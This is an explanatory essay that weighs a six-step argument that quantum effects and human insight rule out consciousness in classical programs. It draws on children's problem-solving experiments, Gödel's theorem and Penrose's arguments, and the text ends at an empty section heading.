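# Quantum effects in the brain, human insight, and whether classical programs can be conscious

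## The argument and the ideas it uses

Quantum theories of mind are hypotheses that quantum physics, the physics of atoms and particles, plays a part in thought or experience that ordinary neuroscience leaves out. Most scientists doubt them. Some proponents also conclude that software on ordinary chips will never be conscious, however clever it becomes. One argument for that conclusion starts from insight, the ability to solve a problem by changing one's assumptions about it, which even small children seem to have.

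German and Defeyter (2000), in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, gave sixty children aged five to seven a puzzle about a toy bear called Bobo, who wants his lion from a high shelf. Bobo is short and cannot jump, but he has a wooden box, some bricks and other objects such as a pencil and a ball. The bricks alone make too low a tower, so the child has to turn the box over and build on top of it. For half the children, the box held the other objects at the start, which made it plainly a container. For the rest, it stood empty beside the objects. With the full box, the five-year-olds who found the solution took about 45 seconds on average, while the six- and seven-year-olds took nearly two minutes. With the empty box, the seven-year-olds were the fastest, at 29 seconds, and the five-year-olds took 56. Each group had only ten children. Adults had shown the same weakness as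 the older children in a 1945 experiment, where they were slow to see that a box full of tacks could serve as a shelf for a candle.

The obstacle is the assumption that a box is for holding things. German and Defeyter explain the result without any physics. They suggest that a young child counts whatever somebody wants to do with an object as its function, so seeing the box used as a container does not settle what the box is for. If so, the five-year-old may never have made the assumption, which is less impressive than overcoming it.

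### The six steps

The argument from insight to unconscious software runs as follows.

1. Humans, children included, can step outside a problem's frame, that is, the assumptions a solver makes about what the problem is and which moves are allowed. Developmental psychologists such as German and Defeyter supply the evidence about children.
2. No classical program, meaning an algorithm on ordinary digital hardware, can do this. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *What is consciousness?*, a biologist and a computer scientist, argue that a program cannot find a new use for an object unless the use already follows from what its programmers put in.
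3. So the brain does something that no classical program does. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose reaches the same point from mathematics: Penrose (1996), in *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, claims that no set of rules can capture mathematical understanding.
4. Quantum processes in neurons supply the missing capacity. Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff place them in microtubules, the protein tubes that support a cell from within, whereas the Oxford physicist Palmer (2020), in *Human Creativity and Consciousness*, looks to noise in very thin neurons and to the channels that let ions through their walls.
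5. This capacity is consciousness, or requires it. Kauffman and Roli propose that people see new uses for things by way of conscious experiences, which arise when a quantum state settles into one outcome.
6. So classical programs cannot be conscious. Penrose holds this because he takes conscious thought to be beyond computation, and *On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) defends a similar conclusion without any appeal to insight, on the ground that a deterministic program leaves no room for experience to influence what happens next.

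Nobody seems to have published all six steps as one argument. The list is reconstructed from authors who each hold part of it, and some of them would object to being grouped together. Kauffman and Roli come closest, arguing all the way from screwdrivers and engine blocks to a quantum mind, but their examples are not about child development and part of their evidence comes from parapsychology. Palmer stops well short of that conclusion. He doubts that "strictly deterministic algorithmic machines" can replicate human intelligence, and he expects machines with some noise in their hardware to come closer.

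The steps are also logically separate. If people can do something that no program can, then brains do something programs don't, but it doesn't follow that they do it through quantum effects. That is a proposal about how brains do it, and it needs its own premises. Penrose, writing about his book *The Emperor's New Mind*, provides one, that mental states depend on the same physical laws that govern inanimate objects. So if conscious thought is not computable, some law of physics isn't either. He then looks for that law in the transition from quantum to everyday behaviour, where he thinks present physics is incomplete. This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how well he has ruled out the other places the law might be found.

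Even if insight requires consciousness, it does not follow that programs without insight lack consciousness. Something without insight might still be conscious, just as many animals that cannot run have a heartbeat, though running requires one. The inference needs the converse premise, that whatever is conscious has insight. Alternatively, one can claim that experience is a certain kind of quantum event. A classical chip would then lack experience whether or not it is good at puzzles, and the argument would not need the children and their boxes.

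Because the steps are independent, refuting one need not refute the others. Penrose (1996) made roughly this point in the journal *Psyche*, replying to critics of his book *Shadows of the Mind*. He did not entirely accept that his physical and biological arguments depend on his logical one, because he saw other motivations for them.

### Algorithms and their limits

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions, each of which specifies exactly what to do next, so someone could carry it out without understanding it. Long multiplication is an example. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a very simple device that could carry out any such list. This device, now called a Turing machine, has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a table of rules. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol being read, a rule specifies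 which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

Most logicians and computer scientists accept that a Turing machine can compute whatever an algorithm can compute. A data centre is much faster, but a Turing machine with enough tape and time could reproduce every step the data centre takes. This is also true of programs that learn, because the rule a neural network uses to change its internal numbers during training is itself an algorithm. A sound proof that Turing machines cannot do something would therefore apply to all classical programs, and Penrose explicitly extends his argument to programs that improve with experience.

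Some well-defined problems cannot be solved by any algorithm. One is deciding whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers. For example, x² + y² = 25 has a solution (x = 3, y = 4), while 3x + 6y = 1 has none, because the left side is always a multiple of three. Every such equation either has a solution or doesn't, but Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no single algorithm gives the right answer for all of them. Mathematicians call such a problem non-computable. This is stronger than calling it hard, because more memory or a faster machine would not help.

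A process can be non-computable without being random. Penrose asks his readers to imagine a toy universe that evolves according to the answers to such equations. Its future would be completely fixed, but no computer could work it out. Palmer, by contrast, calls noise with a quantum origin "as non-algorithmic as it can be" because it is random. The difference matters because engineers can easily give a computer a source of random numbers (Palmer recommends building one into the hardware), whereas nobody knows how to build in the kind of non-computable process Penrose describes.

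### Qubits, entanglement, collapse and decoherence

A bit is always 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a superposition of the two, which physicists write as

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, with |a|² + |b|² = 1.

The weights a and b are complex numbers. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². One standard operation in quantum computing turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. If a qubit starts at 0 and goes through this operation once, a measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it goes through twice before being measured, the result is always 0, because the two contributions to 1 have opposite signs and cancel. Physicists call this cancellation interference, and quantum computers rely on it. It shows that the qubit is not like a coin under a cup, already heads or tails before anyone looks. If the qubit were already either 0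 or 1 after the first operation, the second would again give even odds.

Two or more qubits can be entangled. In the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, each qubit gives 0 or 1 with even odds when measured, yet the two always agree, so describing each qubit separately does not capture the pair. A full description needs a weight for every combination of 0s and 1s, which means four weights for two qubits and about a quadrillion for fifty. That is why classical computers struggle to simulate large quantum systems. They can still do it in principle, which is a problem for the fourth step. Even if the brain were a quantum computer, a classical program could eventually compute anything it computed. Penrose agrees that quantum computers perform no non-computational actions, and he says they do not by themselves explain consciousness, so his account needs a physical theory that does not exist yet.

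Penrose places it in collapse, the change from a superposition to one definite outcome. In textbook quantum theory, collapse happens when a measurement is made, and the outcome is random. Some physicists think collapse never happens and all the alternatives continue to exist. Penrose thinks it is a real physical process that gravity triggers without an observer. His example in Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017) is a speck of dust in two locations at once, which ends up in one or the other within a small fraction of a second.

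Decoherence spreads a superposition into its surroundings, where it is no use for computing. It is easy to confuse with collapse, but it doesn't require the superposition to be reduced to a single outcome. Suppose that a stray water molecule bounces off the qubit in the earlier example between its two identical operations, in one direction if the qubit is 0 and in another if it is 1. The molecule's path now records the qubit's state, so the contributions to 1 no longer cancel, and the final measurement comes out fifty-fifty, as with the coin. Decoherence happens very quickly in warm, wet, crowded places such as the brain.

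### Three meanings of "quantum brain"

People who argue about the quantum brain often run together three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim about quantum effects in the brain, which nobody disputes, is that the brain's chemistry is quantum. Quantum mechanics governs the bonds in every protein, but it also governs the electrons in every transistor, so this claim doesn't distinguish brains from laptops.

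A much bolder claim is that the brain uses superposition or entanglement to think. For this to be true, quantum states would have to last long enough, and have a large enough effect, to change what neurons compute. An ion channel that worked faster because of a quantum effect would not be enough, unless the effect also changed the neuron's role in thinking. Even sympathetic authors acknowledge that there are strong reasons to doubt the claim. Penrose grants that ordinary nerve signals must be treated classically because they are too large and their environment is too disorganised, so he looks for quantum effects in the smaller microtubules instead. *What It Is Like To Be A Quantum Computer* (2026), a speculative paper about what a quantum mind might experience, still says that classical physics best describes human brains, as far as anyone knows.

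The boldest claim is that consciousness is a quantum event. Someone could accept that brains do quantum computing and still reject this claim, because a faster way to compute doesn't explain why anything feels like something. Its supporters also disagree about what causes what. Penrose and Hameroff hold that quantum collapse gives rise to consciousness, while Kauffman and Roli hold that the mind brings about the collapse. The details matter for machines, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) shows in its classification of objections to conscious AI. If consciousness needs only some quantum computation, the objection rules out consciousness in ordinary chips but not in quantum computers.

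The name "quantum cognition" adds to the confusion. It refers to a branch of psychology that uses the mathematics of quantum theory to model human judgement. People's answers to two questions can depend on which is asked first, so that P(A and then B) differs from P(B and then A), and quantum mathematics models this neatly. *Bayes or Heisenberg* (2025) explains that the approach makes no claim about quantum processes in neurons.

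### Intelligence, insight and consciousness

*Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) follows the physicist Max Tegmark in defining intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals and consciousness as subjective experience. A conscious being has a point of view from which things feel some way. Philosophers call these felt qualities, such as the ache of a tooth or the look of red, qualia. Insight is part of intelligence under these definitions, because it is a way of reaching a goal by changing the frame of a problem instead of searching within it.

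The three can occur separately in some cases. A route planner needs a narrow sort of intelligence to find the shortest way across a city, but it doesn't check whether its map is right. A person with toothache has experience but need not have any insight. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) makes a related distinction between having information available for use and having experience; an artificial agent might have the first without giving us grounds to assume the second. Whether insight can occur without experience is an open question, and the fifth step of the argument depends on the answer.

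According to a review in the mathematics magazine Plus, *Shadows of the Mind* treats mind, consciousness, thinking and intelligence largely as synonyms. On that usage, no separate argument is needed to get from insight to consciousness. If the words mean different things, an argument is needed, and some of the testimony that Palmer collects suggests that insight can happen unconsciously. The mathematician Andrew Wiles describes a long period of total concentration, then relaxation, during which "the subconscious appears to take over" and the new idea comes. If he is right about himself, the change of frame happened unconsciously and he became conscious of the result. This is one man's introspection, and a lot of conscious work came first, so it hardly settles whether insight requires consciousness. Kauffman and Roli think that it requires conscious experience. When someone improvises a repair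 in several steps, nothing about the first step shows that it leads anywhere, and they do not see how anyone could succeed without consciously perceiving the relevant possibilities together. But they also speak of ideas that pop into the mind, and they list the unconscious mind these come from among the things their hypothesis does not yet explain.

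## What children do when they step outside a problem's frame

Psychologists study changes of frame with a small set of puzzles, of which the nine-dot problem is probably the best known. Nine dots form a square, in three rows of three, and the solver has to draw four straight lines through all of them without lifting the pen. Most people try one route after another inside the square and keep missing a dot. One solution starts at the bottom left dot and goes up the left column, continuing one gap's width past the top dot. The second line runs diagonally down through the middle dot of the top row and the middle dot of the right column, and ends outside the square, level with the bottom row. The third line goes back along the bottom row to the first dot, and the fourth runs through the centre dot to the top right corner.

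The instructions for the nine-dot puzzle don't require the lines to stay inside the square. Solvers add that rule themselves, usually without noticing, and they can't succeed while they follow it, because no four-line solution fits inside the square.

In the psychologist Karl Duncker's 1945 candle problem, an assumption about an object gets in the solver's way. The solver has to fix a candle to a wall using only a book of matches and a box of tacks, and the answer is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. Someone who wants a platform looks for something flat and sturdy, but a box full of tacks reminds them that boxes open and shut. Duncker called this functional fixedness, and he could measure it because people did better when the same box stood empty beside the tacks. The objects and the goal are the same in both versions, so the difference must come from what the solver thinks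 the box is for.

### Five-year-olds and the full box

The puzzle of Bobo the bear and his high shelf adapts the candle problem for children. The solution times in that experiment are weak evidence because they came only from the children who solved it, between four and nine in each group. German and Defeyter also report follow-up work with a hundred children aged five and seven, where the share who used the box as a step is more informative than the times. Among the seven-year-olds, 89% used the box when it was empty and 18% when it was full. For the five-year-olds it made no difference (65% and 64%). The experimenters also pointed at the box and named it this time, so the older children are unlikely to have thought it was off limits.

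Most psychologists would have predicted the opposite, because young children are bad at setting aside whatever is in front of them, which the full box requires. German and Defeyter's explanation is that young children count any intended use as a function. Earlier experiments with pictures of unfamiliar objects support this. When told that one person made an object to trap bugs and another now uses it to collect raindrops, most adults say it is for trapping bugs. Five-year-olds pick the two answers about equally often. Defeyter and German (2003) call the adult habit of going by the maker's intention the "design stance".

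A more mundane explanation may be that five-year-olds do not know that boxes are containers. German and Defeyter doubt this, because children copy the normal uses of spoons and keys from around their first birthday and can describe what everyday objects are for by age four. But none of that evidence concerned boxes. The researchers acknowledge that only a test with new objects, whose function the experimenter teaches to every child, would settle the question.

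Both readings attribute the five-year-olds' advantage to how they see the problem at the start. German and Defeyter think it very unlikely that five-year-olds are better at changing their view once they are stuck, since the ability to monitor and redirect one's own thinking develops in the early school years. If German and Defeyter are right, only the older children who solved the puzzle with a full box stepped outside a frame.

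### Learning an unlikely rule

A frame can also be an assumption about how causes work. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (2014), compared preschool children with university students on a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it. Some participants first saw a machine that one blicket could start, while others saw one that needed two together. Then everyone watched the same test with three new blocks, D, E and F. In the second, more careful experiment, D did nothing by itself, three times in a row, and neither did E. The machine then started with D and F together, with all three blocks, and with D and F again.

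Someone who expects single causes will conclude that F is a blicket and D is not, but someone who has learnt that this machine needs two blickets will conclude that D and F are both blickets and that E might be one too. After seeing the two-blicket machine, 92% of the children, who were nearly five on average, called D a blicket, compared with 25% of the students. When asked which blocks to use to make the machine go, 20 of the 25 children included D, compared with 9 of the 28 students.

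After seeing the single-blicket machine, most of the children rejected D and none proposed using more than one block, which suggests that they weren't simply fond of saying yes or piling up blocks. Lucas and colleagues also gave another group of students the task with flowers that make a toy bear sneeze. None of the 27 identified the flower equivalent to D, so a fixed idea about electrical gadgets probably doesn't explain the students' difficulty.

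The children's result does not depend on one kind of upbringing. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) reports the same pattern among low-income children and adults in Peru, and among low-income children in the American preschool programme Head Start. It also describes a version of the task about people. Mary and Josie both play on a trampoline and both avoid a diving board, which suggests that the trampoline is safe but gives little evidence about whether Mary is brave. Preschoolers explained Mary's behaviour by the trampoline, while six-year-olds, like adults, tended to explain it by her character, even though the evidence favoured the trampoline.

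In these experiments, researchers show the children evidence for the unusual rule, and the children are more willing than adults to believe it. Liquin and Gopnik used a task that comes closer to testing whether children can find such a rule without being shown it, which is more relevant to the argument from insight. Some blocks earn a reward when placed on a machine, and others cause a loss. After one loss with a black striped block, adults tend to avoid all black blocks, so they never discover that black spotted ones are fine. Preschoolers keep trying everything and learn the true rule, though they incur losses along the way. Much of their success comes from not minding those losses, which is a useful trait in a learner but not obviously a deep one.

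### The hook that young children do not make

The strongest evidence against a general childhood gift for changing frames comes from a task in which children have to make a hook. A small bucket with a sticker in it sits at the bottom of a tall transparent tube, and the child has a straight pipe cleaner, which can lift the bucket out if the child bends its end into a hook. *Making tools isn't child's play* (Beck, Apperly and colleagues, 2011) found that children aged four to seven chose a hook when they were offered one, but that three- to five-year-olds consistently failed to make one. *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?* (Beck, Cutting and colleagues, 2014) reports that 7% of the four- to five-year-olds in the earlier work made the hook unaided, as did 36% of the five- to six-year-olds and all the adults.

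Once an experimenter bends a pipe cleaner in front of them, nearly all children, even three-year-olds, copy the hook and retrieve the bucket, so they have the dexterity to make the tool and understand what it does. Three months after first meeting the task, about 70% of the children in the 2014 study made a hook without help, though most had needed to see one the first time. They could also do it with a tube of a different shape and a pipe cleaner of a different colour. But learning to make this one tool taught them little about questioning what a material is for. Children who had learnt to make a hook from a pipe cleaner did not think of making one from pieces of wooden dowel, or the other way round. Learning to bend a hook also did not help children who then needed to straighten a bent pipe cleaner and push a ball out of a tube.

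Children have done a little better on the task in other studies, including one that reported 44% success among four- and five-year-olds. Success clearly rises with age, reaching 60 to 65% at around eight or nine. Children in Bushman communities, who make more of their own toys and get less direct instruction, also rarely make the hook, so the difficulty isn't limited to children who grow up surrounded by ready-made things.

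Psychologists do not know exactly what holds the children back. Chappell, Cutting and colleagues (2013), in *The development of tool manufacture in humans*, gave children ten seconds to play with the materials beforehand, and it made no difference. Neilson, Cutting and Tecwyn (2026), in *Can object exploration or explanation-generation facilitate innovative problem-solving in 5–7-year-olds?*, asked some of their 83 children to explore the materials first and others to explain how they might use them, while a comparison group did an unrelated activity. Just under half the children made a hook, and neither exploring nor explaining raised the rate. Whichever group they were in, children who handled the objects more, improved their tools as they went along and talked themselves through a plan did better. This correlation may only mean that capable children do more of these things. In another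 study that Neilson and colleagues describe, three- to five-year-olds were over nine times more likely to make a hook when a hook shape was in view.

Young children do well on the box puzzle but badly on the hook puzzle, though both seem to require an unusual use of a familiar object. In the box puzzle, the child only has to turn over an object that is already there. In the hook puzzle, the child has to imagine a shape that does not yet exist, pick it out from all the other things one might do with a pipe cleaner, and then make it. Gopnik thinks that childhood helps with imagining alternatives but not with choosing and carrying out the one that will work.

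Experiments on switching strategies have had equally mixed results. In a classic task with water jars, people learn a long recipe for measuring out an amount, such as 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, and then often keep using it when 23 − 3 would do. In one study, children aged seven to ten took such shortcuts more often than adolescents and adults. In another, use of the shortcut rose with age among Germans, fell among BaYaka foragers in the Republic of the Congo, and stayed level among their Bandongo neighbours. Pope‐Caldwell, Felsche and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures*, tested 325 people from these three groups, aged four to eighty-one, on a game in which they could leave a strategy that still worked for one that might be better. Younger German children explored more than older ones when conditions were stable, but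 Germans got better at the game with age, and the two Congolese groups did too, to some extent. Trying many things and knowing when to switch seem to be separate abilities.

### Explanations without quantum physics

Representational change is the oldest of the ordinary explanations. In 1984 the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed that solvers get stuck because their first description of a problem does not call up the right action from memory, and get unstuck by describing it differently. In his example, two cords hang too far apart for one person to reach both, and the solution is to tie a hammer to one cord and set it swinging. As German and Defeyter summarise the theory, activation spreads through memory from "hammer" to the more general ideas of tool and artefact, then down to "clock" and "pendulum", so that the solver comes to see the hammer as a pendulum weight.

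Ohlsson and Günther Knoblich later distinguished two ways of redescribing a problem. One is to drop a constraint, as in the nine-dot problem. The other is to break up something the solver has been treating as a unit, for example by noticing that a Roman V made of matchsticks is also two separate sticks. Either change may make the solution easy to find, so an insight can feel sudden without the change itself being mysterious. The theory can explain the route from "hammer" to "pendulum" afterwards, but it doesn't predict that activation will take that route rather than one from "hammer" to "nail".

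Lucas and colleagues offer something more exact for their blickets. They treat the learner as weighing each possible rule by how plausible it seemed beforehand and how well it fits what has happened since. For two competing rules, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × how much better the evidence fits one rule than the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence is twenty times as likely under the two-blicket rule as under the one-blicket rule. A student who began by thinking the one-blicket rule 99 times as likely ends with odds of 20 to 99 for the two-blicket rule, or a 17% chance. A child who began by thinking the one-blicket rule three times as likely ends with odds of 20 to 3, or 87%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. The student does worse because a lifetime of using things like light switches and doorbells, which need only one action to work, made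 the one-blicket rule seem much more likely at the start.

Their actual model covers a continuous range of rules. If n blickets are on the machine, the chance that it starts is

1 / (1 + e^(−g(n − b))),

where b sets how many blickets it takes and g sets how reliable the machine is. With g at 10 and b at 0.5, one blicket works more than 99% of the time. If b rises to 1.5, one blicket works less than 1% of the time, while two almost always do. The students' answers fitted a learner who starts out nearly certain that b is low (an average of 0.2, with a variance of 0.05). The children's fitted one with a higher and much vaguer expectation (an average of 1.2, with a variance of 1.9).

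Across all three experiments, the model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.93. This high correlation is weaker evidence for the model than it would otherwise be, because the researchers chose the starting expectations that best fitted those same judgements. The result still shows that ordinary learning from evidence, with weaker starting expectations, is enough to produce the children's advantage.

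Gopnik's preferred explanation is that children search for ideas more boldly than adults. A cautious searcher makes small changes to the current idea and keeps those that improve it. This is efficient, but the searcher can get stuck on an idea that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists. A bolder searcher sometimes accepts a worse idea on the way to a better one. Computer scientists do this with a method called simulated annealing, named after the heating and slow cooling of metal. In the standard version, the program accepts a change that makes things worse by an amount d with probability e^(−d/T). T is called the "temperature", but it only controls how random the search is and has nothing to do with heat in the brain. For d = 2, a temperature of 4 gives a 61% chance of accepting the worse idea, and a temperature of 0.5 gives about 2%. The program starts at a high temperature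 and gradually lowers it. Gopnik suggests that human lives follow a similar pattern, with childhood as the high-temperature phase, supported by parents and grandparents.

Lucas and colleagues say that their data cannot distinguish a hot search from weak expectations. The two differ in principle, because each new observation influences a hot searcher less and a learner with weak expectations more. An experiment that tracked children's beliefs one event at a time might tell them apart, though a child could also have both.

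Findings about the developing brain fit either idea reasonably well. Gopnik points out that young brains form many more new connections than adult ones, and that with age some connections strengthen while others disappear. The prefrontal areas, behind the forehead, also gain more control over the rest of the brain. That control helps with planning but seems to narrow the range of ideas. When researchers interfere with these areas, people give a wider range of responses on tests of divergent thinking. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns plasticity and control in general and not the moment when a child turns the box over. A functional MRI scan of that moment could help show where the change of frame happens, but not whether anything quantum happened inside the cells, because it tracks blood flow through patches of tissue that contain many thousands of neurons.

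### What a quantum account would have to add

These accounts are incomplete, but that helps the quantum theorist only if quantum physics would fill the gap. The differences between ages are poor evidence that it would. A five-year-old's neurons presumably obey the same physics as a seven-year-old's, yet the older child gets stuck on the full box, and the younger one is more likely to get stuck on the hook. A proponent could coherently answer that the quantum capacity is present at both ages, and that knowledge and planning decide whether it shows. But then knowledge and planning explain the differences that the experiments measured, and the quantum capacity does not yet explain any of the results.

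These experiments do not support linking insight to quantum collapse on the grounds that both are sudden. They recorded whether children found an answer and sometimes how long they took, but not whether the answer came suddenly. Even a sudden answer would not need a sudden physical event behind it, because a solver who drops one false rule can find the rest of the solution very quickly.

If children come up with options that were in no sense available to them before, neither the blicket model nor simulated annealing explains how. In the blicket model, the researchers specified every possible rule before any child took part, so the model can only choose among those rules. Simulated annealing has the same limitation because its random jumps stay within a space that somebody has defined.

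It is hard to show that children do step outside a problem's frame. Lombrozo, in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), describes how people can learn something new without new information, by explaining, imagining, comparing or reasoning about what they already know. Someone might know that today is Wednesday and that they should not use a certain car park on Wednesdays, yet still drive into it because they never put the two facts together. On her view, thinking makes implicit knowledge accessible. The box puzzle looks like a case of this, because a child who knows that boxes are solid, that solid things can bear weight and that standing on something makes you taller already has everything the solution requires. To show that a quantum process is needed, one would have to find a solution that children reach but could not have worked out from what they know, even with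 trial and error and some luck.

None of the experiments on children described here isolates such a case, and the main proponents do not rest their arguments on experiments of this kind. Kauffman and Roli name a feature, the discovery of uses that nobody could have listed in advance, but they do not draw it from studies of children. Penrose does appeal to children, but he is impressed by how readily they understand numbers.

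## Penrose's case that understanding is not computation

The strongest argument for the second step, that people can do something no classical program can, comes from mathematical logic. Penrose claims that a mathematician who trusts a set of rules for proving things can always see the truth of some statement that cannot be proved with those rules. If he is right, people have at least one ability that no program can have, whatever explains the children and their boxes.

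### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a list of axioms and rules for deriving other statements from them, stated precisely enough that a program could check any proof. Examples include Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which is strong enough for nearly all of modern mathematics. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved. This result is now called his first incompleteness theorem.

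Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that a claim about proofs becomes a claim about arithmetic. For any system F, he could then write a statement about numbers that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". This is called the Gödel sentence of F, or G(F). If F proved G(F), it could also prove that the proof exists, because checking a proof is a finite calculation, and F would contradict itself. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G(F), which makes G(F) true. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

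Penrose prefers a version about computer programs, which goes back to Turing. Some programs halt and others run for ever. A program searching for a whole number that is not the sum of four squares will never halt, because every whole number is such a sum. A program searching for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes has found none so far, and nobody knows whether it will.

We can number all the programs that take a whole number as input and write C(q, n) for program q running on input n. Penrose's argument concerns a program, A, for recognising computations that never halt. Given q and n, A stops if it establishes that C(q, n) runs for ever, and otherwise keeps going. A need not settle every case, but it must be sound, which means that whenever A(q, n) stops, C(q, n) runs for ever. The argument then has four steps.

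1. Give A the same number twice, so that it examines program n running on n. This task depends on a single number, so some program on the list already performs it. Call that program k. Then A(n, n) is the same computation as C(k, n), for every n.
2. Let n be k. Now A(k, k) is the same computation as C(k, k), so A is examining itself.
3. Suppose this computation stops. Because A is sound, C(k, k) never stops. But they are the same computation, so this is a contradiction.
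4. So the computation never stops. C(k, k) runs for ever, and A never establishes that it does.

Anyone who knows that A is sound knows something that A cannot establish. Even McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, calls this part of the argument "straightforward and convincing".

To return to formal systems, let A search through all the proofs in F and stop when it finds a proof that C(q, n) never halts. The statement that C(k, k) never halts is then true but not provable in F, so it can serve as a Gödel sentence. *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) explains that A is sound as long as F is consistent. If F proved that a computation never halts when it actually halts after a million steps, those steps would also give a proof in F that it halts, and F would be inconsistent.

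### From Lucas to *Shadows of the Mind*

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas made the argument against machine minds famous in his 1961 paper *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, though others had considered it before him. Lucas argued that for any machine proposed as a model of his mind, there is a formula that the machine cannot prove but that he can see to be true. He concluded that no such model is adequate.

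But the machine can carry out most of this reasoning too. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, a philosopher's reply to Penrose, Chalmers (1995) supposes that some consistent system F captures all our reasoning. F could not prove G(F). It could prove that G(F) is true if F is consistent, but not that F is consistent. A person who claims to outdo F therefore has to see that F is consistent, and Lucas gives no reason to think that people can see this about a system as complicated as a human brain.

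Penrose learned about Gödel's theorem as a graduate student in Cambridge in 1952–53, in a logic course he attended out of general interest. Penrose (1996) recalls that his views until then were close to what is now called strong AI, and that rumours that Gödel had found truths forever closed to human reason had unsettled him. He was delighted to learn that the theorem implied no such thing. He read it as showing how to go beyond any system of rules, provided that one can trust those rules.

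In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose turned this into an argument about physics. He summarises the book as claiming that some manifestations of consciousness are "demonstrably nonalgorithmic", and that a computer could not even simulate their outward effects properly. He disagrees with the philosopher John Searle, who accepts that a computer could simulate a brain but denies that the simulation would be conscious. Penrose's claim is riskier because it implies that people can do things that programs cannot.

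*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) states the argument in terms of the halting problem and answers twenty objections to it. The conclusion, which Penrose labels G, is that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. Penrose points out that none of the nine commentators on the book in *Psyche* disputed this. But G still allows that mathematicians use an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they cannot know to be sound. He devotes much of the book to ruling these out.

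### "If I were F"

Penrose also gives a second argument, which is harder to rebut. Chalmers thinks most readers missed it because it was so hard to find in the book. There, Penrose presents it as a dialogue in which a robot mathematician learns from its maker that it cannot be the product of any known procedure, and goes mad. He states the argument more briefly in his 1996 reply, in the voice of a mathematician.

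1. Suppose that F contains every method of proof that humans could ever accept as beyond doubt. Penrose shortens this to "I am F".
2. I trust those methods, since convincing people is what proofs are for. So if I am F, then F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption "I am F". If I am F, this assumption is true, and adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound. So F′ would be sound too.
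4. By Gödel's theorem, G(F′) would then be true, and F′ could not prove it.
5. But I have just worked out, from the assumption that I am F, that G(F′) is true. If F contains all my methods, then F′ should be able to work out whatever I can from that assumption.
6. So F′ both can and cannot reach G(F′). I am therefore not F, and the same reasoning applies to any other system in place of F.

The second step improves on Lucas's argument by deriving F's soundness from the supposition that F is one's own reasoning. Nobody has to establish that soundness by examining F, which might be as complicated as a brain.

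Chalmers and Penrose disagree about how much the argument would establish. In Chalmers' version, the mathematician supposes "I know that I am F", so the conclusion is only that nobody could know that they are F. That would still be a problem for AI, because scientists could never discover which program a human mind runs. Penrose says he needs only "I am F", and concludes that no system that humans could know captures human mathematics, whether or not anyone comes to believe that it does.

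Penrose has always found the simple argument, which he calls the "bare" Gödelian case, sufficient without the second. Some sympathetic readers have told him that the long additions make his case look weaker.

### Stepping outside the rules, and what children know

Penrose's argument resembles the insight puzzles in one respect. In the nine-dot problem, the solver has to draw lines that extend beyond the square, and the rules of F are like that square. Someone working inside F uses its rules to prove things about numbers. To reach G(F), the mathematician has to examine F itself, ask whether it is trustworthy, and draw a conclusion from the answer. Penrose calls this ability "understanding" or "insight", and he says that it is available in principle to anyone who thinks, mathematician or not.

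The resemblance between insight problems and Gödel's argument is limited. A solver of the nine-dot problem has to notice an assumption without being told where to look, whereas Gödel's method is a mechanical procedure. Given the rules of F, a short program can write down G(F), then do the same for the next system and the one after that. The only part that might be beyond a program is judging that F is sound, and it is not obvious that this judgment has much in common with realizing that a box can be turned over.

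Penrose refers to children in both books. *The Emperor's New Mind* closes with what he calls a child's view, in a passage that Quotewise reproduces. He writes that it feels obvious that a conscious mind cannot work like a computer, and that this is "the kind of obviousness that a child can see", until the child gives it up because of careful reasoning and clever definitions. He then gives examples of questions children ask, such as where our streams of consciousness were before we were born. The passage is about candour and gives no evidence that children can do anything a program can't.

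In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose discusses how children learn numbers. Nobody teaches a child to count by listing axioms. The child sees a few small collections, such as three oranges or five oranges, and somehow grasps the whole endless series. Penrose thinks people can do this because the series exists independently of us and our minds can make contact with it. In a sentence that readers have copied to Goodreads' *Shadows of the Mind Quotes*, he writes that the natural numbers have "an absolute conceptual existence independent of ourselves".

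Penrose's argument draws on a result in logic. The usual axioms for arithmetic fit not only the natural numbers but also collections in which extra "numbers" come after all the ordinary ones. Feferman agrees with Penrose that a stronger axiom, about all properties of numbers at once, excludes the extra ones only if one already understands "all properties" in the intended way, and that no formal system fully captures that understanding. But it doesn't follow that a child has that understanding. Nothing a child does with oranges depends on whether the extra numbers exist, so a program that had learnt to count and add from the same examples would pass every test the child passes.

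### Mathematicians make mistakes

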